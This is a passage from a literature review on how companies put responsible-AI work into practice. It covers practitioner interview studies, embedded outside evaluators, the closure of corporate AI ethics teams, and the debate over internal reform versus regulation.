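California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, but it does not let any employee stop a release. An engineer who discovers that a hiring model rejects too many people from one ethnic group would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

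Some of the largest AI developers now review models before release, as most of the 2019 interviewees wanted. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes reviews that a model must go through before staff can use it and before the public can. The company also prepares safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can change them, so they are closer to NIST's approach than to a veto that nobody can overrule.

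Outside assessors working inside AI companies are the closest parallel to the second recommendation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to Anthropic employees' access. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

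The workshop groups had assumed that insiders have the information and outsiders have the freedom to speak, but these assessors have a good deal of both. They still depend on the company for access, so they have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

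## Later research and the closing of ethics teams, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have kept interviewing responsible-AI practitioners, who still know the most about the work. Outsiders could not return to the companies in the 2021 study because Rakova and colleagues did not name them, so later researchers asked different people similar questions. They mostly heard the same complaints.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them, including the one by Rakova and colleagues, mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than that many independent findings would be, because many of the researchers had read one another's work and looked for the same kind of interviewee.

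### Advocates without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides more independent support because it does not cite the 2019 interviews or use their framework. The researchers contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Many others declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

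Ali and her coauthors explain what they heard as "decoupling", a term from organizational sociology for gaps between policies, practices and outcomes. A company may publish a fairness policy that nobody follows, or employees may follow the policy with little effect on the outcome. They expected AI ethics to be especially prone to the second form because its results are hard to measure. That is a problem for the compulsory reviews that most of the 2019 interviewees wanted, since a company could review every product without changing what it releases.

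Product launches and missing metrics were obstacles in this study too. Frequent reorganizations were a newer theme. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Ethics workers relied on personal relationships to get things done, and with each reorganization they could lose allies they had spent months winning over.

Advocates of AI ethics work bore the personal risk. One man who had started AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who were also often the most committed to the work.

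Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the field, a kind of person missing from the 2019 sample. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at work. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is a bad sign for teams whose job is to influence product managers.

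Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, set out to extend the 2019 study by examining in detail the conflicts they thought it had hinted at between the values of individuals and those of their teams. A recruitment agency found them 23 people in 10 organizations, using quotas for attributes such as role, gender and company size, which probably gave them a more varied sample than personal referrals would have. They found that bottom-up and top-down structures both created burdens, though for different roles. They also identified ten "value levers", activities that practitioners used to get colleagues talking about values.

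The finding about top-down structures complicates the 2019 account, in which overburdened individuals mostly needed more organizational support. An order from management may just move the burden to someone else if nobody gets extra time to carry it out.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) builds on the distinction between prevalent and aspirational practices. It examines whether ethics work changes products once a company has made that work official, a question the 2019 study left open. It draws on 2023 interviews with 26 people at eight companies, who built standard tools and processes but had little authority over products. They made progress by presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality assurance.

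The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. An ethics team working this way can fix a problem that is also a legal risk or a defect, but it has trouble with anything else. For example, if a system for monitoring employees were accurate, legal and popular with customers, the team would have no accepted reason to object to it.

### What became more formal

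By 2025, some companies had structures that the 2019 interviewees had only wished for. For *RAI Advocacy*, a 2025 conference paper, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the authors. One advocate described a review committee with a minimum standard that products had to meet before shipping. Others said internal policies saved them from arguing for their work from scratch.

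Advocates of responsible AI still did a lot of arguing. Duran and her coauthors, who cite the 2019 study for obstacles such as a lack of support, identified 14 strategies for persuading colleagues. Some advocates avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about good design. Others retold embarrassing incidents from the news, much as the earlier interviewees had cited ProPublica. Only eight of the 22 participants had responsible AI in their job descriptions, and many described the work as draining. One said that making requests for resources and "getting shut down over and over again is taxing".

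*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is unusual because it draws on observation of people at work. In 2023, the researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one organization whose governance team had produced templates, workflows and training. Most of the data scientists ignored these materials. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. One team filled in its assessment templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

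The researchers concluded that these data scientists lacked motivation more than guidance. They also argued that people outside obviously sensitive fields have seen so many headlines about biased algorithms that they no longer react to them, which suggests that the ProPublica question may be somewhat less effective than it was in 2019.

Their alternative was the "sticky story", generated by a language model, about a surprising and severe harm that the practitioner's own system could cause. In one, software for scheduling elevator repairs neglects an elevator because few people use it, although a disabled employee depends on it. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment measured attention and ideas, so it is unclear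 whether anyone went on to build a better product.

Other sources confirm that the work has become more common but remains patchy:

- De Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, interviewed 25 software practitioners, who often worked on fairness, inclusiveness and reliability but gave less attention to transparency and accountability. Unclear accountability had also been the main complaint about internal structures in 2019.
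- techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) describes the field in Britain as still lacking clear roles, career paths and standard training.
- Deng and colleagues found more specialized jobs and routine fairness testing in studies from 2023 onward. At some companies, documentation had become part of employees' performance indicators.

The consulting firm BCG (2022) announced that 25% of the 1,093 executives in a global survey had comprehensive responsible-AI programs, but that seems to be the share among executives who said responsible AI was already a top priority at their company. According to VentureBeat, only 52% of those surveyed reported any program, and 79% of those programs were limited in scale and scope, which leaves about 11% with a program that was not limited. The survey predates the boom in generative AI, and it counted programs, which may not employ anyone full-time.

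The research is thinnest on generative AI. Most of the studies that Deng and her coauthors reviewed concern older systems that classify or predict. A team can compare those systems' error rates between groups, but it is much harder to define a fair output for a chatbot that can write about anything. It is also harder to tell who is responsible, because the company that trained the model may never see how people use it, and the company that built an application on top may know little about how the model works. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) examines product managers who deal with generative AI, and defines ethics washing as the gap between principles and regular practice. By that definition, publishing principles is not ethics washing if the company regularly acts on them.

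### The closing of ethics teams

While researchers were documenting these new roles, several of the best-known teams disappeared. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her, as The Guardian and others reported. Google dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on handling confidential files. Both left before the final version of "Where Responsible AI meets Reality" came out.

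Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the study, joined Twitter in 2021 to lead its machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company cut her team in mass layoffs, Wired reported.

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. During that reorganization, an executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

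These events are hard to reconcile with steady progress from prevalent to emerging to aspirational practices. All four companies had already moved from volunteers to paid specialists, a change many of the 2019 interviewees hoped for. Twitter's new owner reversed that change in about a week.

Rakova and her coauthors answered this objection in advance by warning against reading the stages as a straight line, and the theory they took from Orlikowski also allows for reversals. But readers could easily miss the warning. Varanasi and Goyal, for instance, describe the study as a roadmap from current conditions to aspirational ones. The framework also does not explain what would make a company move backwards.

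The theory of decoupling explains this better. Ali and colleagues note that it predicts either gradual change or repeated waves of reform separated by periods of calm, because the new activities stay separate from the company's main business. A company can easily create a separate team when the public is angry and close it when money is short or competitors are moving faster.

The closures do not show that responsible AI work declined overall, because some of the people moved to other teams and companies were hiring specialists elsewhere. But researchers who interviewed current employees in 2025 mostly met people whose jobs had not been cut, which could make the profession look more secure than it is.

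Later departures had different causes. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Both left by choice and had worked on the dangers of the most advanced models. Most of the people interviewed in 2019 worked on problems such as bias in ordinary commercial products, so the resignations are weak evidence for or against the study's findings.

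### Internal reform or outside pressure

The main dispute in this literature is whether companies can solve the problem with better internal structures, or whether power and profit stand in the way and only laws or outside pressure will help.

Işık and Goswami (2026) make a good case for internal reform in *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review. They interviewed more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives, and found that responsibility often had no clear owner, that ethics had little connection to business strategy, and that teams lacked staff, training and tools. Some companies only tried to improve their reputation, but Işık and Goswami think the main barrier is the difficulty of turning principles into practice.

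Their best evidence is that some companies have made the changes. A financial services firm appointed an ethics lead for each project. A health care analytics company made an ethics checklist a condition for putting a model into production, and built the checklist into the software that engineers already used. A Nordic energy company added "impact awareness" to its data scientists' performance reviews. The 2019 interviewees had included very similar practices in their "dream state", so at least parts of it are achievable.

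It is less clear that these changes work. The article relies on people's accounts of reforms at their own companies and does not count harms before and after. The most telling case is a European telecommunications firm that gives teams an award for hard choices, such as shelving a promising model because it was unfair. The article does not report how often the firm has shelved a profitable model, though that figure would help settle the dispute.

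Those who emphasize power cite people who see a problem and cannot act on it. *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 review by Ruster, lists four barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of AI development among many people, and organizational culture. On the lack of power, Ruster cites David Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist. Many did nothing about them because they feared losing their income, their future job prospects or their visas. Training would not have helped these engineers much, because they already knew what was wrong.

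Ruster cites the 2019 interviews to make the same point, that responsible AI depended too much on each individual's power and resources. The review also concludes that technical tools change algorithms and procedures but not a company's incentives or purpose, where many of the barriers are. The closures also support this view. Microsoft's team had experience and a place in the organization, but it was still closed when executives wanted products released faster.

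Practitioners often want regulation. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that it would make executives take responsible AI seriously, especially if it came with fines, and some hoped it would settle questions they had to answer alone. They also worried about crude rules, such as forcing every platform to collect demographic data. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) likewise treats better and more extensive regulation as the ideal, and explores other ways to motivate companies in the meantime.

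Privacy is probably the best example of what law can do. Four surveys in the review by Deng and colleagues compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Many European practitioners said they knew about responsible AI because of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies also created policies and jobs in anticipation of laws not yet in force.

But the same review gives reason to doubt that law is enough. In finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without providing the expertise to do it. The review also cites Lauren Edelman's research on American discrimination law, which found that employers responded to vague rules by creating personnel procedures, and that courts tended to accept these procedures as evidence of compliance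 even if little else had changed. A law that only requires companies to have a review board could likewise do little to improve their products.

The two sides partly agree, since a law needs people inside the company to carry it out, and advocates inside already use the prospect of regulation to win arguments. They disagree about what happens when responsible AI costs the company a lot of money. Internal structures look insufficient in that case, because the executives who want the money can abolish them. Outside rules have a better chance if they make companies show what they did about the risks they found, as Deng and her coauthors recommend, instead of asking only for the right committees and documents.

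None of this evidence is conclusive, because most of it has the same weaknesses as the 2019 study. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. The studies' samples came mainly from the United States and Europe. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. One of the better checks on change over time comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this is still evidence of what practitioners believed.

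If a company opened its records from before and after it closed its ethics team, researchers could compare reviewed products with unreviewed ones, which the 2019 study did not do.
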